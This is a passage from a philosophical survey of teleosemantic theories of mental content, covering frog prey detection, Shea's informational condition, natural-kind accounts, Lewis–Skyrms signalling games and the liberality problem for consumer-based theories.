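Karen Neander thinks the right answer is "small, dark, moving thing", or something close to it. Her informational teleosemantics rests on response functions. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and it has a response function if selection favoured it for responding in that way. Suppose red things cause a visual system to enter a state, RED, and selection favoured the system partly for this. Then the system has the function of producing RED in response to red things, and RED represents that something red is there.

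The full definition, which Neander offers only for sensory and perceptual states, has to rule out causes that are too close to the animal, such as light on the retina. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state R represents C, and not some nearer cause, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

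The frog responds to objects by responding to the light they reflect, and not the other way round, so the signal represents the objects.

Neander's use of the word "response" keeps this reasoning from extending the content to food. A fly's size and movement affect the frog's eye, but its food value does not. Selection can favour only dispositions that some animals have, and no frog has had an eye sensitive to nutrients. Responding to small, dark things was beneficial because they were usually nutritious, but Neander treats their food value as a background fact about the frog's evolution. The absence of infection is another such fact, so infected flies are not a problem for her account.

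Neander supports this choice of contents with research on how toads recognise prey. In experiments begun in the 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved strips of card around it and counted how often the toad turned towards them. When a strip moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toad turned more often for longer strips, up to a limit. When a strip moved crosswise, with its long side leading, the toad turned less often as the strip got longer, and soon ignored it. Ewert also recorded from the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, and found a class of cells whose responses to the strips followed much the same pattern.

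To explain how the toad's brain tells the two kinds of strip apart, a scientist has to describe how its cells combine information about an object's length and its direction of movement, but need not mention the food value of worms. Neander thinks a theory of content should serve such explanations, and the experiments support her claim about what they need. The experiments do not refute Millikan, because she already holds that a signal can represent something other than its cause.

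A drawback of Neander's theory is that a frog snapping at a pellet has made no mistake, because its state represents a small, dark, moving thing and the pellet is one. The state can still be false when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. This brings back Fodor's worry that a signal could be false only when something had broken down. The worry does not apply everywhere, because a person with healthy eyes can see a grey patch as red when the surrounding colours create an illusion, and Neander can count that as an error. For the frog, though, her theory seems to rule out ordinary mistakes like snapping at a pellet, which made the example interesting.

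Other objections concern causation. Todd Ganson points out that vision judges distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. If contents must be causes, it is hard to see how these judgements can be about distance. Millikan adds that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. Neander can reply that such thoughts are not sensory states, but the thoughts would then need a different theory. Carolyn Price and Artiga doubt that the clause excluding nearer causes fits with the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it fits but gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

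### Shea's input condition

Shea brought the producer in for a different reason. John goes to the fridge because he believes there is a beer in it, and the truth of his belief helps explain why he comes back with one. Godfrey-Smith had briefly suggested that teleosemantics makes such explanations empty, and Shea developed the argument in 2007. If a signal's content is whatever condition makes the response to it succeed, then "the snap succeeded because the signal was true" seems to mean only that the snap succeeded because the condition for its success held. Shea compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who says a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

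Shea's remedy was to add a condition on the input side, as Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, explains. A signal R carries correlational information about a condition C if, for some common natural reason within some region of space and time,

P(C | R) > P(C | not R).

On Shea's amended theory, infotel-semantics, C must still be the condition that made the consumer's responses succeed. But R must also carry correlational information about C, and its having done so in the past must help explain why the system exists today. The definition of this information does not mention success, so Shea thinks that when we call a signal true, we say more than that the condition for success held.

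The extra condition changes nothing for the frog, because the firing does raise the probability that food is present, and the content can still be "frog food". It also excludes few signals that could have evolved, since an animal gains nothing by responding to a signal that has no connection with what it needs. The condition might matter if the connection later disappeared. Suppose eagles die out on an island and the monkeys continue to give eagle calls at passing clouds. For Millikan, each call still means that there is an eagle, and is false. But if the relevant region is the island as it is now, the calls carry no information about eagles, and on Shea's theory they would no longer represent eagles.

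Artiga doubts that such weak information can explain what Shea wants it to explain. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and females of a predatory species imitate the flash and eat the males that come. The flash therefore raises both the probability that a mate is present and the probability that a predator is. More importantly, if information is a matter of correlation, false signals carry the same information as true ones, so it is unclear how information could explain why one response succeeded and another failed.

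New signals are a further difficulty for Shea's condition. A bee might perform a dance that no bee has performed before, indicating a place where there is no nectar. That dance has never correlated with nectar there, so by Shea's condition it has no content, yet it seems to be false. Shea could instead require a correlation between the whole system of dances and the places they indicate, but his condition as stated applies to each signal separately.

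Artiga also argues that the standard theory was never circular. A drug has a dormitive virtue if it is disposed to put people to sleep now, which is what we wanted to explain. But a signal's content depends on what made earlier responses succeed, which leaves open whether the present response will succeed. Shea had considered this reply and thought that moving the connection into the past did not make the explanation more substantial.

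Artiga seems to be right, though perhaps for a different reason. Saying that a drug contains something that puts people to sleep explains very little about why it does so, but saying that it contains morphine explains a good deal, even if chemists looked for morphine only because of the drug's effect. Similarly, on this theory we use past success to find out what the frog's signal represents, but the answer is food at a certain place, and the presence of food there is a good explanation of why the tongue brought some back. The signal is also part of the explanation, because it sent the tongue to that place and not somewhere else.

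Millikan replied to Shea in the same journal issue. She agreed that simple systems depend on natural information, but thought Shea had chosen the wrong kind, and she favored her own notion of "locally recurrent natural information". Tracks in a wood may carry this kind of information about quail if quail made the other tracks like them nearby and there is a reason the pattern continues from one part of the wood to the next. But she denied that we need to mention information of any kind when we explain an animal's success by the truth of its representations.

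After this reply, little of the dispute remains. Millikan and Shea both think that frogs can make useful signals only because their surroundings are regular in certain ways. They disagree about whether these regularities help determine a signal's content or only help the producer get it right often enough. The difference matters mainly in unusual cases, like the island monkeys and the new dance, where Millikan's verdicts are more natural. For example, if a monkey gives an eagle call at a cloud after the last eagle has died, it still seems to be making a mistake.

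But Millikan's reply to Shea does not make the producer irrelevant to content. She needed facts about what the hoverfly's eye can detect to exclude fertility from the content of its signal. In a 2017 book she also argued that representations always carry natural information about their contents when their producers work Normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this adds to her original theory.

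### Real kinds and best explanations

Martínez himself proposes that the content of a simple signal is a natural kind, rather than any one property on the list. He draws on the philosopher of science Richard Boyd, who has proposed that many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters", groups of properties that regularly occur together because some underlying mechanism maintains them. A mechanism like the frog's could evolve only because properties the frog can detect, such as being small and dark, kept occurring together with properties that are useful to it, such as being nutritious. Something must have kept these properties together, and in this case it was the reproduction of flies, which makes more small, dark, nutritious things.

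To find the content, we start with the properties that the detector has the function of indicating, then look for the mechanism that keeps them together. The content is the kind made up of all the properties that this mechanism keeps together. If several mechanisms fit, we take the one that maintains the smallest cluster. Without this restriction, if the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis says, a frog's signal might absurdly turn out to represent the Earth.

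If the frog's prey were all flies, its signal would mean "fly" on this account. Martínez describes an imaginary creature, Democritus, which grabs any round, orange thing near it. Most of these things are peaches, so its state represents a peach and is false when a cardboard orange triggers it.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, adopts part of this idea but raises two objections. First, patterns of light on the retina also occur regularly with flies and help explain why the detector evolved, so it is unclear why the cluster excludes them. Second, some animals seem to represent simple properties like redness, which is probably not a homeostatic property cluster.

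Artiga therefore begins with the consumer, as Millikan does. He lists the properties required in the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success. This excludes patterns of light, because they never provided food. The content is then the property on the list that best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, has wings and is nutritious, whereas being small or being nutritious does not explain the other properties. So the signal again means "fly". If redness is the only property on the list, the content is that something is red.

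Real frogs eat many kinds of prey. Artiga discusses the same complication for dragonflies, which eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and much else. No single kind explains all the useful properties of this prey, so he accepts a content like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", which the English word "bug" roughly captures. This disjunction is less worrying than the ones that troubled causal theories, because it excludes pellets, which never helped the animal's ancestors. Martínez may have more difficulty with a mixed diet, because the reproduction of flies does nothing to maintain the properties of worms, and a mechanism that maintained both would probably maintain many other things too.

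Why should relations among the properties of flies settle what a frog's state means? Martínez answers that stating a representation's content is a compressed way of explaining why the representation exists, and flies are central to that explanation. Artiga adds that content also explains behaviour. On this account, toads snap at bits of cardboard because they falsely represent them as flies. Ewert's results cast doubt on Artiga's claim. Toads hunt a strip moving lengthwise but ignore the same strip moving crosswise, and the features in Neander's contents explain this difference, while the fact that a toad represents prey does not. "Fly" is more helpful in explaining why toads have a system for catching such things at all.

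Artiga's theory depends on the consumer, because the consumer's needs supply the list of properties. Neither Martínez's definition nor Neander's mentions a consumer. But a peach detector would not have helped Democritus's ancestors if they had not grabbed and eaten the peaches, and a frog's eye would have been no use for hunting if its signals had never moved the tongue. Both theories therefore require the animal to use the signal in some way, though they do not obviously require a separate part of the animal whose job is to read it.

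## Signalling games as a model of producers and consumers

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis devised a model that separates the producer of a signal from its consumer, so we can change what one of them does and see what happens to the signal. Lewis wanted to explain conventions of meaning, such as the code that Paul Revere agreed with the sexton of a Boston church: one lantern in the tower if the British army came by land, two if by sea. The sexton could see the army but could only hang lanterns, while Revere, who could see only the lanterns, could prepare the defences. In models of this kind, the producer is called the sender and the consumer is called the receiver.

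Lewis's senders and receivers were rational and had many beliefs about each other, so his model did little to explain what gives a belief its content. In 1996, Brian Skyrms dropped this assumption and showed that natural selection can produce the same arrangement in organisms with little or no psychology, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*.

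### The game and how it evolves

In the simplest version, the world is in one of two equally likely states, S1 or S2, and only the sender sees which. The sender produces one of two signals, M1 or M2, which have no meaning beforehand. The receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts, A1 or A2. If the act fits the state (A1 in S1, or A2 in S2), both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0.

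A sender's strategy is a rule that assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy is a rule that assigns an act to each signal. There are four of each, which makes sixteen combinations. Lewis called a combination a signalling system if it gives both players the maximum payoff whichever state occurs, and only two of the sixteen do.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| First system | M1, then A1 | M2, then A2 |
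| Second system | M2, then A1 | M1, then A2 |

In both signalling systems, a player who changes strategy alone does worse, so each system is a strict Nash equilibrium, and the game has no others. Swapping the two signals turns one system into the other without changing any payoff. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) takes this symmetry to show that meaning in the game is purely conventional.

Now imagine a large population whose members meet at random and take turns as sender and receiver. Members with higher payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their strategies. The replicator equation describes how the population changes:

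dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is that type's fitness (its average payoff), and φ is the average fitness of the population.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the population follow the first system and 40 per cent the second. Two members who follow the same system always succeed together, and two who follow different systems always fail, because the receiver takes each signal the wrong way round. A follower of the first system meets another with probability 0.6, so the fitness of that type is 0.6. The fitness of the other type is 0.4. The average is

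φ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

and the first type grows at the rate

0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.048.

The second type shrinks at the same rate. If we treat this as the change over one generation, the shares become 0.648 and 0.352, and the next change is larger, about 0.068. The first system takes over only because more of the population followed it at the start.

Even with all the other strategies included, almost every starting population evolves into one of the two signalling systems. Learning can also produce a signalling system. In one of Skyrms's models, the sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state and draws a ball to choose a signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball to choose an act. After a success, each adds another ball of the colour just drawn. Mathematicians have proved that in the simplest game this process leads to a signalling system with probability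 1, although neither player needs to know what the other is doing.

### Receivers that ignore the signal

Signalling is harder to establish when one state is much more common than the other. If S1 occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver that always performs A1 succeeds 90 per cent of the time without looking at any signal. Suppose all receivers do this, and the senders happen to produce M1 in S1 and M2 in S2. The signals correlate perfectly with the states, but everyone's payoff is 0.9 whatever the senders do, so selection does not maintain the correlation. It might persist for a while or drift away.

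A receiver that responded to these signals would raise its payoff to 1, and selection would then favour the senders' habit too. But if other senders produce M2 in both states, a receiver that performs A2 whenever it sees M2 will succeed with them only 10 per cent of the time. Evolutionary models of this game therefore often end in a pooling equilibrium, in which senders use one signal for every state and receivers ignore it.

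So to last, a practice of signalling needs receivers whose responses vary with the signal and are beneficial, as well as a correlation between signal and state. *Signals that make a difference* draws a related distinction between the information a signal carries and the information that flows through a network to affect what happens, and argues that Skyrms measures only the first.

### Content as a change in probabilities

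Skyrms nevertheless thinks that probabilities are all we need to describe a signal's informational content. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets out the measure. The content of a signal M is a list with one entry for each state:

⟨log₂ [P(S1 | M) / P(S1)], log₂ [P(S2 | M) / P(S2)], …⟩

An entry is positive if the state is more probable given the signal, negative if it is less probable, and zero if the signal makes no difference. Suppose that two states are equally likely and that M raises the probability of S1 to 0.8. The entries are then log₂ 1.6, which is about 0.68, and log₂ 0.4, which is about −1.32. Averaging them with the new probabilities as weights gives the quantity of information in the signal:

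0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Unlike Dretske, Skyrms does not require the signal to make any state certain. He treats content that a sentence could express, such as "S1 or S2", as the special case in which the signal reduces the probability of every other state to zero.

Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver has no use for the change in the probabilities. To decide whether to take an umbrella, we need to know how likely rain is, and it doesn't matter how likely it was before the forecast. He suggests taking the new probabilities as the content, which in the example above would be ⟨0.8, 0.2⟩.

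This revision still does not explain error, which is a more serious problem. If a sender ever produces M in state S2, the probability of S2 given M is above zero, so S2 is one of the states that M leaves open. A content of the form "S1 or S2" can therefore never be false, for much the same reason that the crude causal theory could not allow Joan to mistake a fox for a cat. Skyrms says that a signal carries misinformation when it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain. But any signal that a sender uses for two states will do this, even if the sender is honest. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, agrees that Skyrms's account cannot handle misrepresentation. He proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which senders use different signals for different states.

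Skyrms knew that functions offered another solution. He wrote in 2010 that a good teleosemantic model could be added to his theory where it applied, but that informational content did not require one. That is true of informational content as he defines it. But he also discusses two players whose signals carry as much information as signals can, even though the receiver performs the wrong act in every state. He admits that it seems natural to say these players have not successfully transmitted the information. He explains that transmission succeeds when the receiver acts as it would if it knew the state directly. This explanation depends on the receiver's interests, which his measure of information does not include. Mann argues in *Consequences of a functional account of information* that even the quantity of information is relative to the function of whoever uses it.

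### Content that depends on payoffs

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* that teleosemantics is another way to interpret the same games, without adding anything to them. Senders that produced M1 in S1 left more descendants because receivers responded with A1, so producing M1 in S1 is a selected-effect function of today's senders. Receivers have the function of responding to M1 with A1 for the same reason. On a theory like Millikan's, M1 therefore represents S1. Such a theory fits the model well, since in a signalling system the senders' behaviour exists partly because of the receivers' behaviour, and vice versa.

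In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) develop the idea quantitatively. They keep informational content, defined by the probabilities of the states given the signal, and add a second kind, functional content. A signal has functional content only if a selection process is holding the players' strategies at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to that signal differently than to at least one other. Its functional content is the state or states that made this response beneficial and so helped to keep the strategies in place.

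To find these states, we first calculate each player's baseline, the average payoff when the receiver always uses the one act that is best without signals. A state counts towards the content of M only if the sender produces M in that state and the response then gives both players more than their baseline. For each such state, we take the smaller of the two gains and multiply it by the probability of the state given M. We then scale the results to add up to 1.

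One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals. Both players receive the same payoffs:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The players do best if the sender uses M1 for both S1 and S2 and M2 for S3, and the receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3. Without signals, the best single act is A3, so the baseline payoff is (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4. The response to M1 yields 7 in S1 but only 4 in S2, which is no more than the baseline. The informational content of M1 is therefore "S1 or S2", while its functional content is "S1".

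This result is a little strange because it implies that M1 is false whenever the sender produces it in S2, even though the players are using their two signals as well as possible. The signal also helps them in S2, where they receive 4 instead of the 0 they would have received from A3. We could instead compare the payoffs state by state, which would make the functional content of M1 "S1 or S2". But M2 would then have no content, because the receiver would have performed A3 in S3 anyway. Shea and colleagues say that their formula is not final, and the choice of baseline seems to be its weakest part.

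Functional content is more convincing in a case of dishonest courtship. Males can give a display that lowers the payoff of a high-quality male by 0.25 and of a low-quality male by 0.5. Every male gets 2 from mating and 1 from not mating. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 from refusing. In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males display, along with enough low-quality males to make up half of those displaying. Females accept half of the males that display. Mating with a displaying male then gives a female 1 on average, the same as refusing. A low-quality male that displays gains 0.5 on average from the chance of mating, which equals what he loses by displaying. No individual can do better by changing only its own strategy.

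Both high-quality and low-quality males may display, so the display has no informational content that could be false. But accepting a displaying male benefits the female only if he is of high quality, so Shea and colleagues conclude that the functional content of the display is "high-quality male". When a low-quality male displays, the signal is false, and he deceives the female if she mates with him. If she refuses, he has only tried to deceive her. Biologists already describe such males as lying, which informational content alone cannot justify.

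Planer and Godfrey-Smith apply the same distinction to frogs. If a frog's eye cannot tell flies from harmless specks, the informational content of its signal is "fly or speck", while the condition for a successful snap is "fly". They think we need not decide which of these is *the* content, because a signal can be related to the world in several ways and different explanations may require different ones. Neander and Millikan would then have less to disagree about. They would still have to settle what counts as a mistake, since the frog is wrong about a speck only if the content is "fly".

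The games also don't settle the choice between "fly" and "food", because whoever builds the model decides what the states are, and the calculation returns the label they chose. William Harms, who also connected these games with teleosemantics, was worried enough about how to divide the world into states objectively that he left external states out of his model and used only the states of the sender's senses and the payoffs that go with them.

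The model is more helpful for deciding whether a signal describes or directs. In a signalling system, M1 corresponds equally well to the state S1 and the act A1, so it could mean "S1 obtains" or "do A1". Lewis suggested that the answer depends on which player has more discretion. The signal is descriptive if the receiver can choose its act in light of other things it knows, and directive if the sender chooses and the receiver complies. This may explain why beliefs seem purely descriptive even though they guide action.

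### When interests conflict

So far the players have mostly wanted the same things. Skyrms gives an example in which they partly disagree, again with three equally likely states.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | sender 2, receiver 10 | both 0 | sender 10, receiver 8 |
| S2 | both 0 | sender 2, receiver 10 | sender 10, receiver 8 |
| S3 | both 0 | both 10 | both 0 |

Both players want A2 in S3. In S1 and S2 the sender wants A3, while the receiver prefers A1 in S1 and A2 in S2. If the sender used a different signal for each state, the receiver would choose its own favourite acts, and the sender would get 2 instead of 10 in S1 and S2. So the sender uses M1 for both states and M2 for S3. A receiver that sees M1 can guess between A1 and A2 and get 5 on average, or perform A3 and get 8 for certain. It therefore performs A3, and neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

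Skyrms calls this universal deception, because M1 always raises the probability of a state that does not obtain, to the sender's advantage. Godfrey-Smith replies that the sender merely withholds information, since M1 means "S1 or S2", which is true whenever the sender produces it. In real deception, he argues, some uses of a signal maintain the signalling practice and others exploit it. For example, a male vervet may give a false alarm call to get rid of a rival, but if most calls were false, monkeys would stop responding to them. In Skyrms's example, using M1 in S1 and using it in S2 maintain the practice equally well. Shea and colleagues agree with Godfrey-Smith, and on their definition M1's informational content is the same as its functional content.

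### Whether content needs cooperation

Millikan requires the producer and the consumer to have evolved to cooperate. Biologists have often used weaker conditions. Stegmann (2005) reports in *John Maynard Smith’s notion of animal signals* that Maynard Smith defined a signal as a trait that evolved to change another organism's behaviour, benefits the sender, and works through the receiver's evolved response. This definition does not mention a benefit to the receiver. Artiga counts Stegmann among the philosophers who reject the requirement of cooperation. Some biologists have gone further and suggested that when the interests of sender and receiver diverge, we should stop talking about information and say that senders manipulate receivers.

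In *Attribution of Information in Animal Interaction*, Mann argues that the more two organisms' interests coincide, the more appropriate it becomes to describe their interaction with the mathematical theory of communication rather than game theory, and to say that their signals transmit encoded information. The organisms need not be intelligent, and his main example is the honeybee dance, where interests coincide closely.

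Godfrey-Smith and Martínez searched hundreds of thousands of three-state games by computer to test how much common interest players need for signalling. They measured common interest by how closely the two players' rankings of the acts agreed in each state. As expected, games with more agreement were more likely to have an equilibrium with informative signals, and those signals were more informative. But a few games had such equilibria even though the players' rankings were exactly opposed in every state. This may be because rankings leave out the size of gains and losses. If one player's gain always equals the other's loss, informative equilibria seem to be impossible, although Planer and Godfrey-Smith know of no proof.

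These results suggest that content requires some common interest between sender and receiver, but much less than full cooperation. Receivers must benefit enough from responding, and senders from those responses, for selection to maintain both signalling and responding. This can hold overall even if many individual signals harm the receiver, as the displays of low-quality males do.

A referee put a harder case to Shea and colleagues. A sender uses M1 in two equally likely states, S1 and S2. The receiver's response gives the sender a payoff of 5 in S1 and 0 in S2, and gives the receiver 0 in S1 and 5 in S2. Each gets 2.5 on average, compared with 2 if the receiver ignored signals, so both benefit from the practice, but never on the same occasion. By the formula for functional content, M1 has the content "S1" for the sender and "S2" for the receiver, so they share no content. On a purely consumer-based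 theory, the content would be "S2", but if the sender must also have the function of helping the receiver, as Millikan's full definition requires, it is doubtful that M1 represents anything. The most natural answer is perhaps "S1 or S2", since the response would benefit neither player in any other state. Shea and colleagues consider this answer but have found no rule that allows it without also making every signal that pools several states a perfect signal of some broader state.

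## How complex a consumer has to be

A receiver in a signalling game needs only a rule that pairs signals with acts. Kidneys, leaves and gunpowder all follow rules of this kind. A theory that requires nothing more of a consumer therefore counts many things as representations that hardly anyone would call representations. Philosophers call this the liberality problem. It concerns why some states have content at all, unlike the disputes about the frog, which were about which content its signal has.

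Millikan's theory does not count dark clouds as representing coming rain, even for an animal that takes shelter when it sees them, because nothing has the function of producing clouds before it rains. It doesn't count a biceps contraction as a representation either. The contraction moves the forearm, but the bones there do not have the function of changing what they do in response. It also excludes tree rings and smoke, as Artiga points out in *Liberal Representationalism* (2016), because they do not pass between two mechanisms that evolved to work together. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations.

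### The spark and the hormone

Patrick Butlin, who proposed a solution in 2020, illustrates the problem with a flintlock pistol. Pulling the trigger makes a flint strike steel, which gives off a spark that lights the powder. The trigger, flint and steel have the function of making a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when a spark touches it. The spark therefore has a producer and a consumer, yet it would be very odd to say that the spark represents to the powder that someone has pulled the trigger.

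Peter Schulte had already found a biological case, which can't be excluded, as the pistol might be, because a gunsmith made it. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. The hypothalamus is the producer and the kidneys are the consumer. Saving water helps, in the Normal way, only when the blood is too concentrated, so on Millikan's theory vasopressin represents that the blood is too concentrated. Kim Sterelny had made a similar complaint about saliva in 1995. The salivary glands produce it when there is food, and it prepares the digestive system, so it would seem to represent food.

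The objection is that calling vasopressin a representation sounds odd and also seems to explain nothing extra. We could say that vasopressin represents high blood concentration and directs the kidneys to save water. We could also say that high blood concentration causes one organ to release vasopressin, that vasopressin causes the kidneys to save water, and that both organs have the function of responding this way. The second explanation seems to leave nothing out, even when the system fails. If a tumour releases vasopressin when the blood is already dilute, we can call the signal false, but we explain just as much by saying that the hormone is present under the wrong conditions.

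Tyler Burge developed this thought into a general objection to teleosemantics in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argued that attributing accuracy conditions to bacteria and other simple organisms "gains no empirical traction", and concluded that psychology should treat representation as a basic kind that nothing simpler explains. Butlin and Schulte think a reductive theory can still work with a further condition.

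Butlin allows that calling a state a representation may not always improve an explanation. Representations may form a real kind whose members share a cluster of properties, and some very simple members might not be of much interest. But if a theory counts many states as representations and gains nothing by doing so, a narrower kind may better fit what scientists are trying to explain.

### Several cues for one condition

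In "Basic Minds" (1995), Sterelny asks what separates organisms that represent their surroundings from those that merely react to them. His answer is about how an animal detects things, and he explains it by comparing ants with the piping plover, a small shorebird.

Many ants recognise dead nestmates by chemical cues and carry them out of the nest. In Argentine ants, the living also have the chemicals that prompt removal, but they produce others that mask them. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile.

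When a predator approaches a piping plover's nest, the plover performs a display that draws the predator away from the chicks. The display varies with the predator's distance from the nest, its line of approach and how threatening it is. Different patterns of light can trigger the display. A fox crossing the beach and a fox coming straight at the nest produce very different images on the plover's retina, but the plover responds to both as predators.

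Sterelny connects this difference to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's distinction between two kinds of explanation. An actual-sequence explanation of a football result would list the passes and the goals. A robust-process explanation might be that the winning team controlled the midfield. The second is less detailed, but we learn from it that the team would probably have won even if its striker had missed, because someone else would have scored.

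We can explain a plover's display by describing the exact pattern of light that reached its eye, or by saying that it saw a predator. The second explanation is robust, because the same predator would have set off the display from a different angle. For the ant, Sterelny thinks the robust explanation mentions only chemicals, because the ant takes anything with the right chemicals on it, dead or alive, to the refuse pile. He therefore attributes representations to plovers but not to ants.

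Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) adds an account of why some animals need more than one cue. It starts with what he calls detection systems, which map a cue in the environment directly to a response (Spurrett, *The Natural History of Desire*). They work well in a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably go with what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, things that matter in the same way may look different, and things that look the same may matter differently. The environment is hostile when other organisms cause the mismatch, as when a predator hides or a parasite imitates its host.

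Reed warblers live in a hostile environment of this kind, because cuckoos lay eggs in their nests. To decide whether to reject an egg, they use its size, the time at which it appeared and whether they have seen a cuckoo nearby. Some invented figures show how this can help. Suppose that each of three cues is right 80 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a warbler goes by the majority. It will be right with probability

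0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose that cuckoos evolve eggs of the right size, so that size is no better than a coin toss. A warbler that relied on size alone would fall from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. One that used all three cues would now be right with probability

0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80.

It does as well after the cuckoos' trick as the simpler bird did before it. Sterelny calls this ability robust tracking.

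A state that robustly tracks a condition may still serve only one purpose. The warbler's state leads it to keep or reject an egg, and perhaps does nothing else. Sterelny therefore adds a second dimension, response breadth, which is the range of behaviours a state can help cause. Decoupled representations are at the far end of this dimension. They register how things are without being for any particular action. An animal that knows where a fox has its den can avoid the place or keep its young away from it, and might even scavenge there while the fox is out. An ant uses the same state to recognise a corpse and to carry it off, so its state is more like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. Sterelny thinks beliefs evolved from simple control systems through increases in both robust tracking and response breadth.

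The two works seem to answer slightly different questions. "Basic Minds" looks for a boundary, whereas the book, according to Christensen's *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, describes increasingly complex grades of representation, starting with simple detection. If detection is the lowest grade, the ants do have representations after all. Decoupling would then help explain what is special about beliefs, but it wouldn't show that simpler states have no content.

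### Perceptual constancy

Burge draws a boundary close to the one in Sterelny's 1995 paper, but in terms of perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a property as the same when the stimulation it causes changes. For example, a white page looks white in sunlight and in shade, although far more light reaches the eye in the sun.

Constancy of size is easy to describe mathematically. For small angles, the angle that an object takes up in the visual field is roughly

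angle = height / distance.

A fox 40 centimetres tall takes up 0.04 radians of the visual field at 10 metres but only 0.02 radians at 20 metres. An animal half as tall also takes up 0.02 radians at 10 metres, so a visual system cannot tell it from the more distant fox by the angle alone. If the system also has information about distance, it can multiply the angle by the distance and get the same height for the fox in both places.

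According to Burge, mechanisms like this make perception objective because they separate features of the world from features of the stimulation. Without them, a state merely registers information. It correlates with some condition, which may be useful to the animal, but does not represent that condition as accurate perception does.

Schulte accepts the boundary but not Burge's view that we cannot explain representation in simpler terms. In 2015 he proposed two requirements for a sensory state to be a representation. The system that produces the state must have the function of producing it when some condition holds in the world, and it must do so by responding to a range of stimuli that each indicate that condition. These requirements involve only causes, functions and indication, so they are compatible with teleosemantics. Non-sensory states can also be representations, but only in creatures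 that have sensory representations.

The plover's state passes this test. The magnetic bacterium seems to fail, because it responds only to the pull of its magnets. Vasopressin also fails if only one kind of stimulus triggers its release, as Schulte's critics and allies assume for the sake of argument. In fact, a large loss of blood also triggers the hormone, but this is a separate condition that requires saving water rather than another sign that the blood is too concentrated.

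De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, agrees with Burge that talk of representation in bacteria is trivial, but defends the link between accuracy and biological function. Burge argued that an animal may wrongly perceive a predator and flee without any failure of function, so inaccuracy and malfunction must be different. De Sá Pereira answers with the example of a tiger stalking a deer. The tiger has to keep track of the deer's size as the distance changes and its colour as the light changes, and it would rarely catch anything if it usually got these wrong.

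The tiger example shows that accurate perception can be what a system is for. It doesn't show that every inaccurate perception is a malfunction, but a consumer-based theory doesn't need that claim, since it already allows a needless alarm to be false when nothing has malfunctioned. Burge's example of fleeing prey is therefore more of a problem for theories that attribute error to a malfunction in the producer.

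It is also uncertain whether constancy marks the boundary of perception. Ned Block, who agrees with Burge on most of these matters, doubts that genuine perception involves constancies, as de Sá Pereira notes.

### A bee's use of a scent

Butlin objects that the constancy requirement excludes some genuine representations. When a honeybee detects the scent of a particular flower in the hive, it may fly to a place where it has found those flowers before. The scent presumably puts the bee into an internal state, and a single kind of stimulus produces this state: a certain mixture of chemicals at the receptors on the antennae. The bee has no constancy mechanism for this state but uses it in a sophisticated way. Where it flies depends on its memory of where the flowers grow. Learning from rewards can change its response, and it can make the same flight for other reasons.

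Burge could accept that the state is not a representation, since he thinks that olfactory states usually aren't. But Butlin's point holds without the bee example. How hard something is to detect has little to do with how complicated the best response to it is. An animal may need several cues to detect a predator and then always run away. It may detect something else by one unmistakable smell and then have to consider its memories, hunger and the time of day before responding. Sterelny's two dimensions therefore allow all four combinations.

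| | Mostly one use | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | an ant's detection of corpses | a bee's detection of a floral scent |
| Several cues | a warbler's detection of a cuckoo's egg | a person's belief that there is a fox nearby |

Sterelny's 1995 argument and Schulte's condition both separate the top row from the bottom. Butlin thinks the difference between the columns matters too, although he ends up with a different account of it.

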